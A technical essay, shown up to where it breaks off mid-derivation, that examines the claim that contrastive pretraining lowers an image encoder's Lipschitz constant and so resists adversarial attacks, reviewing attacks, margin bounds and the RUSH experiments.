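# Does contrastive pretraining make image encoders robust to adversarial attack? The Lipschitz argument and its tests

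## Adversarial attacks, contrastive pretraining and Lipschitz continuity

Contrastive pretraining trains an image encoder without labels. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called the image's representation. Training makes altered copies of every image and adjusts the encoder so that copies of the same image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. A small classifier can then learn to name the object in an image from its representation. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image, usually too faint for a person to see, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) first described such attacks on deep networks. Researchers still disagree about whether contrastively pretrained encoders resist these attacks better or worse than encoders trained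 with labels.

The question matters mostly because the best-tested defence, adversarial training, takes so much computation. The model learns from attacked versions of its own training images, and the program has to compute those attacks afresh at every step. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, counted seven gradient computations per attack in the standard recipe. Each takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the total grows roughly eightfold. Adversarially trained models also tend to lose some standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

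Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *RUSH*, claimed that standard pretraining makes encoders somewhat robust even without adversarial training. They called this natural robustness and built a defence on it by adding randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier reported that pretraining did not reduce vulnerability by much, although the pretraining methods of 2014 had little in common with today's contrastive ones.

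### Attacks and their budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for an image x that a classifier correctly assigns to class c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a class other than c, z has legal pixel values, and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may move each image by a distance of up to ε.

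A budget must specify how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The three give very different numbers for the same attack. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by the full amount moves the image an ℓ2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 and an ℓ1 distance of about 96. An ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is therefore much tighter than a direct comparison with 8/255 suggests.

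The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes do so much damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy considered a single linear unit that computes w·x. If the attacker adds ε to each input value whose weight is positive and subtracts ε from each one whose weight is negative, the output rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that is a rise of about 0.96, from changes that nobody would notice one by one. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a whole network by treating the loss L, the measure of the classifier's error, as if it were linear near x:

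x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

∇L is the gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the error grows fastest. FGSM needs to compute it only once. With ε = 0.25, FGSM produced an error rate of 89.4 percent in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent.

A single straight step makes poor use of a large budget, because the loss bends. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate under FGSM of 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets anywhere from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

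xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their version of adversarial training, the recipe with the seven gradient computations, searches for the network weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget. A network trained this way reached 46 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack.

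PGD can still miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein traced many failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the classifier's output scores. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves every decision the same, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 defence worked this way, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because the attack cannot find useful gradients, even though adversarial examples exist.

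Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. FAB uses gradients to search for the nearest decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps the ones that help. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded 10 percent for 13 models. Robustness claims based only on FGSM or one PGD setting therefore deserve some suspicion.

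All these attacks compute a fresh change for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change v that fools the model on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that such changes exist, that they can be almost invisible, and that they often carry over to networks other than the one the attacker used to find them. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes the definition as two conditions, a size limit ξ and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ:

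‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Some ways of finding v need labelled images, while others need no images. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy) also describes attacks that ignore labels and distort the network's internal features as much as the budget allows. These attacks can target an encoder that has no classifier yet.

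### SimCLR and its relatives

Pang and colleagues based their argument on SimCLR, a contrastive method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). Each training step starts with a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, by cropping and resizing, distorting the colours and blurring, for a total of 2N copies. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form a negative pair. Each copy therefore has one positive partner and 2(N − 1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives in the largest batches that Chen and colleagues tried.

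The encoder, by default a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns each altered image into a representation h of 2,048 numbers. A small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter vector z of 128 numbers, and the loss works on z. For a positive pair (i, j) it is

loss(i, j) = −log ( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ), with the sum over all k ≠ i

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a positive constant, the temperature. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent; much of the literature calls it InfoNCE. It amounts to a multiple-choice problem: given one altered copy, pick its partner out of everything else in the batch.

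Suppose the batch has two images, so each copy has one partner and two negatives, and a copy's similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each negative. At τ = 0.5, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. At τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.999 and the loss is close to zero. So at a low temperature, only negatives that are nearly as similar to the copy as its partner still affect the encoder's training. Chen and colleagues compared several temperatures and got the best representations at 0.1.

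After pretraining, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. They can then train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder (a linear probe) or train the encoder as well (fine-tuning). With a linear probe on ImageNet, SimCLR reached 69.3 percent accuracy using a standard ResNet-50 and 76.5 percent using one four times as wide, the latter matching a standard ResNet-50 trained on labels.

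The missing head matters in practice. Chen and colleagues added noise to some images during pretraining, then trained small networks to tell from the vector alone whether an image was noisy. The networks were right 59.6 percent of the time when given the head's output, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 99.5 percent of the time when given h. So whatever insensitivity to noise the loss produces is largely in the head, which the user discards, and the final classifier receives a vector in which the noise is still easy to detect.

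Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the contrastive loss does to the vectors themselves. They took a network f whose outputs all have length 1 and so lie on a unit sphere. In SimCLR that describes the normalised z, since the cosine ignores length, and not h. They then let the number of negatives M grow without limit. After subtraction of log M, the loss approaches

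−(1/τ) · E[ f(x)·f(y) ] + E[ log E[ exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ) ] ]

where E is an average, x and y form a positive pair, and x⁻ is an image drawn independently of x. The part before the plus sign is smallest when both members of every positive pair get the same vector. Wang and Isola call closeness of positive pairs alignment. The part after the plus sign is smallest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity. An encoder trained on a finite set of images cannot be perfect at both, because perfect alignment collapses all copies of an image into one point and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

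Uniformity applies to images regardless of what they show. In a batch drawn from ten equally common classes, about one negative pair in ten consists of two images from the same class. The loss pushes the images in these false negatives apart, as it does for any other negative pair.

The experiments on robustness include several related methods, not all of which use negative pairs. MoCo, in its original form, keeps a long queue of vectors from earlier batches to serve as negatives, so it does not need SimCLR's huge batches. BYOL and DINO use no negatives. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different alteration of the same image, and DINO trains a student network to match the output distribution of a slowly updated teacher. SwAV assigns images to clusters and trains the encoder to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy. *Contrastive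 Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) points out that SwAV has no contrastive loss, but that its rule that all clusters be equally full still spreads the representations out. Barlow Twins also uses no negative pairs, though *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes its architecture as similar to SimCLR's. It trains the encoder to make each output number agree across the two copies while keeping different output numbers uncorrelated.

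### Lipschitz constants and the margin guarantee

The case for natural robustness runs through a quantity from mathematical analysis. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs u and v. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It is global when u and v may be any inputs whatever and local when both must lie near one particular input. An attacker with a small budget never leaves the neighbourhood of the original image, so the local constant is the one that decides what an attack can do there.

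For a smooth function f, the Lipschitz constant is determined by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The Jacobian's largest singular value at x is the largest factor by which f can stretch a small change to x. If the singular values are 3 and 0.1, a change of length 0.01 moves the output by about 0.03 in the most sensitive direction and about 0.001 in the least sensitive. With ℓ2 distances, the local constant over a small ball around x is the maximum of the largest singular value within the ball, and the global constant is its maximum over all inputs.

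Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, but multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, since the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. According to *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix for ℓ2, or the largest row sum of absolute weights for ℓ∞, and the common ReLU activation has constant 1. The resulting bound is often too loose to be useful. On the networks that Finlay and colleagues tested, it was between 10¹² and 10²³, while the largest gradients they measured on data were around ten. Measured gradients give only a lower bound, because sampling can miss the worst point. Vision transformers may have no finite global constant at all. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity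 in Deep Learning*, note that standard self-attention, the core operation of a transformer, has no finite global constant over arbitrary inputs, although it has local ones.

A small Lipschitz constant does guarantee some robustness, and the derivation is short for a linear classifier on top of an encoder. Let the encoder f be K-Lipschitz in ℓ2, and let the classifier give class i the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h = f(x). Let c be the class with the highest score.

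1. An attack of ℓ2 size at most ε moves the representation by at most Kε.
2. The classifier switches from c to a rival class j only if the representation crosses the flat surface on which the two scores are equal. The distance from h to that surface is the gap between the scores divided by ‖w_c − w_j‖.
3. Let r be the smallest such distance over all the rival classes. If Kε < r, the representation cannot reach any of the surfaces, and the prediction cannot change.

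Any perturbation smaller than r/K is therefore guaranteed to be safe. Luo and colleagues prove a version for a whole classifier, in which the gap between the top two scores replaces r, and K is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on the norm.

Suppose the top two scores differ by 1.2, the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, and no other class comes close. Then r = 0.6. With K = 4, an attack of size 0.1 moves the representation by at most 0.4 and must fail. An attack of size 0.25 could move it by as much as 1.0, so the guarantee no longer holds. The attack may still fail, because K describes the worst direction, which may not lead towards the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues likewise wrote in 2013 that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large ones do not imply them. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is much more demanding. It allows an attack to move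 a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, so this classifier would need K below about 0.345 for the guarantee to hold.

The argument must account for the distance r as well as K, because rescaling the encoder's outputs can lower K without making the model more robust. For example, halving every number the encoder outputs lowers K from 4 to 2. A newly trained linear probe can compensate by doubling the classifier's weights. Every image, attacked or not, then gets the same scores as before, so the model is exactly as robust as it was. The difference between the weight vectors now has length 4, so r drops to 1.2/4 = 0.3, and r/K is 0.3/2 = 0.15, the same as the original 0.6/4. An encoder that sends every image to the same point even has K = 0, but it cannot classify anything. A lower Lipschitz constant is evidence of robustness only if the distances between representations and decision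 boundaries have not shrunk along with it.

Normalising the vectors to length 1 prevents rescaling, which is one reason contrastive losses do it. SimCLR, though, normalises only after the projection head, so the representation h that the classifier reads has no fixed length. Comparing the raw K of two encoders at that layer is therefore not very informative.

### Robust accuracy and relative drop

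Two encoders rarely start from the same standard accuracy, which makes their scores under attack hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues therefore report the relative drop, the share of standard accuracy that a model loses under attack:

relative drop = (standard accuracy − robust accuracy) / standard accuracy

The choice of measure can change which model ranks as more robust. For example, model A might have a standard accuracy of 95 percent and a robust accuracy of 38 percent, while model B has 70 and 35. Model A gets more attacked images right, but model B is more robust by relative drop, because it loses 50 percent of its accuracy under attack and model A loses 60 percent.

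Robust accuracy matters most to someone deploying a model, since it measures how often the model will be right under attack. Relative drop is better for testing whether a training method makes representations more fragile, because it does not penalise a method for starting from a lower accuracy. However, it can make weak models look robust. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has standard and robust accuracies of 10 percent, and so a relative drop of zero.

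## The argument that contrastive pretraining lowers the Lipschitz constant

Pang and colleagues, who presented RUSH at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, make the case for natural robustness in about a page. They start from the Lipschitz inequality for the encoder f:

d_z(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ K · d_x(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d_x is the distance between two images and d_z is the distance between their representations. If xⱼ is an attacked copy of xᵢ, at most a small distance c away, the attack can move the representation by at most Kc. As in the margin guarantee, a small K therefore keeps the movement small.

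The rest of the argument connects K to training. Contrastive pretraining gives similar representations to images with similar content, and Pang and colleagues write this goal as an average over close pairs:

minimise E[ d_z(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ] over pairs with d_x(x₁, x₂) ≤ c

Training needs a supply of such pairs, so they replace the arbitrary close pairs with SimCLR's positive pairs, t₁(x) and t₂(x), which are made by applying two random alterations, t₁ and t₂, to the same image x. An encoder that does well on this objective gives similar outputs for similar inputs. They conclude that pretraining is "heuristically minimizing the Lipschitz constant" and so makes the encoder robust. They do not extend the claim to the classifier on top, which is why their method adds randomized smoothing.

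"Heuristically" is a fair description, because the page contains no theorem and Pang and colleagues leave to future work a principled analysis of how the representations help the classifier. The argument contains a sound idea, which is easiest to see when the alterations are tiny amounts of random noise. But SimCLR's alterations are large crops and colour changes, and for those the argument has several gaps.

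### An average over pairs and a worst case

The Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of output change to input change, whereas the training objective averages output changes without dividing them by input changes. Suppose one positive pair is 10 apart in pixel space and its representations are 0.5 apart, while another pair is 0.1 apart and its representations are 0.2 apart. If the objective uses squared distances, the first pair contributes 0.25 and the second 0.04, so training mostly pulls the first pair's representations together. But the first pair's ratio is only 0.05, while the second's is 2. K is therefore at least 2, and would remain so even if training made the first pair's representations identical.

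Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument in *Compressive Visual Representations* a year before RUSH and were more explicit about its limits. They modified SimCLR to discard information that two altered copies of an image do not share. Their extra loss term measures how much the encoder's output distribution differs between x and x + Δx. Divided by ‖Δx‖², that difference is a lower bound on the squared Lipschitz constant. Lowering this bound does not necessarily lower the Lipschitz constant K, because the steepest slope may lie between unsampled points. Lee and colleagues accepted that their method could in theory still learn highly non-smooth functions, but they expected it to smooth the encoder near the training images and said it would be surprising if the result were less smooth than plain SimCLR. They also suggested, but did not try, dividing each pair's term by its squared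 distance to penalize the steepest pairs more.

The gap between average and worst case is especially large for images, because they have so many dimensions. Suppose that near some CIFAR-10 image the encoder's Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and the rest are zero. The output then responds to a single direction v in pixel space and ignores the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it. Now change the image by a random δ of length r, with every direction equally likely. On average, the squared length r² divides evenly among the 3,072 dimensions, so the part of δ that lies along v has a mean square of r²/3,072. The root-mean-square movement of the output is

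10 · r/√3,072 ≈ 0.18r

An attacker who knows the Jacobian puts the whole change along v and moves the output by 10r, about 55 times as far.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result about predictions. To switch the label of a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change, with high probability and up to constant factors. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries are flat enough, and the estimates fitted trained deep networks closely. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m). An attacker with 1 percent of the dimensions, or about 31 for a CIFAR-10 image, needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. A network can therefore be very stable under random changes and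 still be easy to attack. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found large differences between clean and attacked representations after standard training, whether contrastive or supervised.

The objective also averages over alterations, so an encoder can fail badly on rare ones. In *ArCL*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) gave an example in which each "image" is two numbers, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The class depends only on the sign of the first number, and the alteration multiplies the second by a random factor, also standard normal. They proved that the average distance between positive pairs can be arbitrarily small while the classification error still differs by a fixed amount between two particular factors.

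An encoder with this property is easy to build. It outputs the sign of the first number (1 or −1) when the second number is between −t and t, and 1 otherwise. If t is large, nearly all altered copies fall inside the range, so positive pairs nearly always match. But multiplying the second number by a factor much larger than t moves nearly all the images outside the range, where the output is always 1 and carries no information about the class. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the average over alterations with the largest distance between any two copies of the same image. They aimed to improve accuracy on new kinds of images, not resistance to attack.

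Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved a theorem that gets from the average to the worst case. They wanted to explain why classifiers built on contrastive representations are accurate on unaltered images. Let R(*a*) be the share of images that have two altered copies whose representations are more than a distance *a* apart. Huang and colleagues point out that a small average distance does not directly imply a small R(*a*), and they connect the two as follows.

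1. They separate m discrete alterations, such as crops and flips, from continuous ones, such as colour distortion, which have n adjustable settings. Each setting runs from 0 to 1.
2. They divide the range of settings into small cubes with sides of length b. If the image changes by at most M per unit of change in the settings, two copies from the same cube are at most M√n·b apart in pixel space.
3. They assume that the encoder is K-Lipschitz. The representations of those two copies are then at most KM√n·b apart, so no copy can stray far from the average of its cube.

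The result is

R(a) ≤ C(a) · √(average squared distance between positive pairs)

C(a) = the minimum over b of 4 · max(1, m²b²ⁿ) / ( b²ⁿ · (a − 2√n·KMb) )

where b must be small enough to keep the last bracket positive. A larger K requires smaller cubes, and once the cubes are small, C(a) grows in proportion to K²ⁿ. Colour distortion has four settings (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue). With n = 4, doubling K makes the bound 2⁸ = 256 times weaker.

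The theorem thus assumes what Pang and colleagues set out to show. They infer a small K from good alignment, but Huang and colleagues need a bound on K before they can infer anything about the worst case from alignment. Even with that bound, the theorem covers only the worst crop or colour change, not the worst pixel change that an attacker could find. A later lemma in *Adv-SSL* (2024) also requires a Lipschitz encoder to get from average alignment to the largest distance between copies. This assumption is demanding. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) argues that a low constant is realistic only for simple networks, since modern deep networks can memorise random noise. It reports a relatively high estimate for its own encoder, which was trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels.

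### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

In the first half of the RUSH argument, c is how far an attacker can move an image, but in the second half it is how far apart two altered copies of an image can be. The two halves can be combined only if both distances are small when measured the same way.

Altered copies of an image are far apart in pixel space. The code that Pang and colleagues published multiplies an image's brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. In a uniform grey image with every value at 0.5, a factor of 0.6 lowers each value by 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness steps. This moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 11, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits at most 1.74. Crops can change individual pixels by even more, since a dark object may replace bright sky.

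Pang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say d_x should be treated as a distance in "semantic space", and acknowledge that ℓ2 distance does not keep a rotated copy within c of the original. They suggest that Wasserstein distance would. If the brightness in an image were sand, Wasserstein distance would measure how much sand one would have to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. A slight rotation moves all the sand a short way, so the distance stays small even if many pixel values change a lot.

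Redefining the distance makes the training objective consistent, but it removes the link to attacks. A bound on how much the representation changes per unit of semantic distance limits an ℓ∞ attack only if every small pixel change is also small under the same semantic distance used for the alterations, and the argument does not establish this.

A toy encoder shows how the link can fail. Let each image consist of two numbers, p and q, and let the alterations change only p. Let the encoder's output be 100q. Both copies of an image get the same output, so alignment is perfect, but an attacker who changes q by 0.01 moves the output by 1. Contrastive training might even favour such an encoder, because the encoder has to tell different images apart and can only use q to do so if it ignores p.

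An encoder with a small Lipschitz constant in Wasserstein distance would resist some attacks very well. Suppose an attack takes a greyscale image with an average brightness of 0.5 and raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8/255, like a chessboard. Moving the excess brightness over by one pixel undoes the attack. Averaged over all the brightness in the image, that is a move of about 0.03 pixel widths, much less than the full pixel width needed to shift the whole image by one pixel. But SimCLR trains on crops and colour changes, and its loss doesn't directly limit how the encoder responds to other changes that are small in Wasserstein distance. The usual Wasserstein distance also requires both images to have the same total brightness, so it doesn't cover changes in overall brightness.

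The alterations cover few of the directions in which an image can change. A random crop has four continuous settings (area, shape, and horizontal and vertical position), and colour distortion has another four. Small changes in these eight settings can move an image in at most eight independent directions out of 3,072. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) states the general result that a penalty on differences between altered copies controls the Jacobian only along the surface that the alterations trace out. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction. It limits how fast representations change with an alteration's settings for a fixed image, and contrasts this with limiting how they change with the image itself.

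Some of the stability may still spread to other directions, because the same weights process every image. In *On minimal variations for unsupervised representation learning*, Cabannes, Bietti and Balestriero (2022) noticed in small experiments that training on altered copies, which need not look like real data, stops a network from taking arbitrary values away from the data. An older method that uses only the original data points could produce large values there, which they thought made it vulnerable to adversarial attack. This is a reason to expect some benefit from strong alterations, but the experiments used only two-dimensional data and don't show how large the benefit is.

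### What negative pairs do to the constant

An encoder that sends every image to the same point has K = 0 and perfectly satisfies the objective that Pang and colleagues wrote down, but it is useless. As Cabannes and colleagues explain, self-supervised methods therefore need a second requirement that keeps the representations diverse. In SimCLR, the negative pairs do this. RUSH's training loss includes them, but the argument about K does not.

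Alignment favours a lower K, but uniformity limits how far K can fall, because it pushes the representations of negative pairs apart. By definition, K is at least ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ for any two different images u and v. When vectors are evenly spread over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, most pairs are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If two images are 4 apart in pixel space and their representations are 1.41 apart, K is at least 0.35.

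This floor does not rule out robustness. Let two images from different classes be a distance s apart, and let their representations be a distance D apart. Any flat boundary that separates the representations comes within D/2 of at least one of them. Since K is at least D/s, the guaranteed safe radius r/K for that image is at most

(D/2) / (D/s) = s/2

D cancels out, so spreading the representations more widely does not lower this ceiling. No classifier could exceed it, because an attacker who can move either image by s/2 can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and the classifier cannot give that image two labels.

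In common image datasets, the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found that the closest pairs were 3 to 7 times the usual attack budget apart, after three duplicate or noisy images were removed from one dataset. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that when classes are separated like this, a two-layer Lipschitz network can reach 100 percent guaranteed robust accuracy on the dataset. The network in the proof essentially looks up the nearest stored image, so the result is little evidence of how well such a network would classify new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in finding robust classifiers that generalise well, and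 that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

False negatives can reduce the radius within which the Lipschitz argument guarantees robustness. Suppose a dataset contains two nearly identical photographs of the same car, 1 apart in pixel space, and training pushes their representations 1.41 apart. K is then at least 1.41. Representations on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so the boundary between two images of different classes comes within 1 of at least one of their representations. For that image, a guarantee based on the global constant has a radius of at most 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71, even if the nearest image from another class is 4 away and a radius of 2 would otherwise be possible. The image may be safer than this suggests, because the local constant around it could be much lower than the constant between the two photographs of the car.

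A lower bound on K also doesn't limit how large K can be. Between the two images that are 4 apart, one encoder might change gradually, at a rate of 0.35. Another might make the whole change of 1.41 within a distance of 0.01 of the first image, so its K would be at least 141. Each image has the same representation under both encoders, so this negative pair contributes the same amount to the loss in each case.

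Negative pairs might also improve robustness by increasing r, the distance to the decision boundary in the margin guarantee, rather than by lowering K. A theorem in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) suggests that an image is safest when its representation is close to that of a training image from its own class and far from those of other classes. A trainable loss based on this condition closely resembles InfoNCE. However, the theorem depends on classes, and SimCLR has no labels. Its loss also separates an image from others of its own class, which works against keeping their representations close.

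### Small random noise as an alteration

The argument becomes much stronger if one of the alterations is a small amount of random noise. Let one copy be x and the other x + δ, where δ adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every pixel value. If the noise is small, the encoder is almost linear over that distance, so f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. The average squared distance between the two representations is then

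E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ E[ δᵀJᵀJδ ] = σ² · ‖J‖²_F

‖J‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Only squares remain because the products of noise in different pixels average out to zero. *Tied-Augment* (2023) gives this derivation and classes the result as a Tikhonov regularizer, a long-established penalty on functions that change too fast. *Noise & pattern* (2025), which uses a variant to detect anomalies in images, puts the error of its approximation at order σ⁴, so halving σ makes the error about 16 times smaller. If both copies get their own noise, the right-hand side doubles.

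The largest singular value cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, because its square is one of the terms in the sum. Alignment under small noise therefore gives an upper bound on how much the encoder can stretch a tiny change at x, in any direction. For tiny changes, this bound also covers the earlier example, where one singular value is 10 and the rest are zero. Random noise mostly misses the sensitive direction, so the encoder multiplies its length by only about 0.18, but that length is about 55σ, so the output moves by about 10σ. The average squared distance is 100σ², which gives a bound of 10, equal to the largest singular value.

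Cabannes and colleagues checked on a toy problem that the two quantities lead to similar encoders. They generated points in two interlocking half-moons and trained one network to align each point with a noisy copy and another to minimise the Jacobian norm directly, both with a constraint to keep the outputs diverse. Linear probes then classified points by which of four parts of the half-moons they came from. Their accuracy was 96.1 percent with noise and 97.3 percent with the Jacobian, where guessing would give 25 percent. In theory the equivalence is harder to exploit in images, because they have many dimensions and the number of points needed to estimate how fast a function changes from differences between points can grow exponentially with the dimension.

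Even with noise, a low loss does not guarantee a robust encoder. One reason is that the loss can fall while the Jacobian's largest singular value stays the same. Suppose the Jacobian has one singular value of 3 and a hundred of 1, so their squares sum to 109. If training halves the hundred smaller ones, the sum drops to 34. The loss from noise has fallen by more than two thirds, but the worst-case stretch is still 3.

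There is also little to gain from lowering K once it is moderately small. Let σ be 8/255, so that the noise is typically as long as the largest attack within the usual ℓ∞ budget, 1.74. On a sphere of radius 1, where a boundary comes within 1 of at least one of any two classes, the margin guarantee would need K below about 1/1.74 ≈ 0.57 for that class. If one singular value dominates the Jacobian, the squared distance between the noisy and clean representations changes as follows:

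| Largest singular value | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.00098 |
| 0.57 | 0.00032 |

Squared distances on this sphere can be as large as 4. Lowering K from 10 to 1 reduces the loss noticeably, but lowering it from 1 to 0.57 reduces the loss by less than a thousandth, and the pressure to keep different images apart can easily outweigh that. Larger noise increases the pressure to lower K, but the linear approximation may then fail. The default noise in RUSH is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, so σ is about 0.17 and the noise has a typical length of about 9.6, more than five times that of the attack. An encoder could respond weakly to noise at that distance and still be steep close to the image.

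The loss also averages over images. If the mean of ‖J‖²_F over the training images is 4, at most 4 percent of them have a Frobenius norm of 10 or more, since 4/10² = 0.04. This limits the slope at most training images, but not throughout the region around each image that an attacker can reach. It covers new images only if the smoothness generalises.

Finally, the loss acts on the output of the projection head, so the Jacobian in the formula is that of the encoder and head together. A small change to the image can therefore alter the encoder's output sharply while barely altering the head's. Chen and colleagues found that the head discarded almost all information about rotation, the alteration that Pang and colleagues use to explain semantic distance, while the encoder kept much of it. After pretraining that included rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, small networks could identify the rotation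 67.6 percent of the time from the representation h, which the classifier receives, but only 25.6 percent of the time from the head's output, barely better than guessing.

Standard SimCLR does not use noise, which Chen and colleagues tried only in side experiments. RUSH drops SimCLR's blur and adds noise to one copy in each pair. The strongest version of the argument therefore supports RUSH's modified pretraining, but the claim of natural robustness was about contrastive pretraining in general. When Pang and colleagues tested a SimCLR encoder with no noise at any stage, a PGD attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6 percent to 0.0 percent.

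## The RUSH experiments with contrastive pretraining and random noise

Pang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10 from 0.0 to about 78 percent by adding random noise in pretraining, in training the classifier and in classifying new images. The attacks had the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Under the same limit, the best adversarially trained network of the same size in their comparison scored 59.9 percent. The gain could come from the contrastive encoder, from the noise, or from an attack too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist. The tables in the RUSH paper help separate these explanations.

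### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that decides by majority vote. The smoothed classifier adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved how far an attacker can move an image without changing the vote.

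Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies gets class c, and that p is more than one half.

1. Many classifiers would produce the same share p. The one that is easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack.
2. For that classifier, the image is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.
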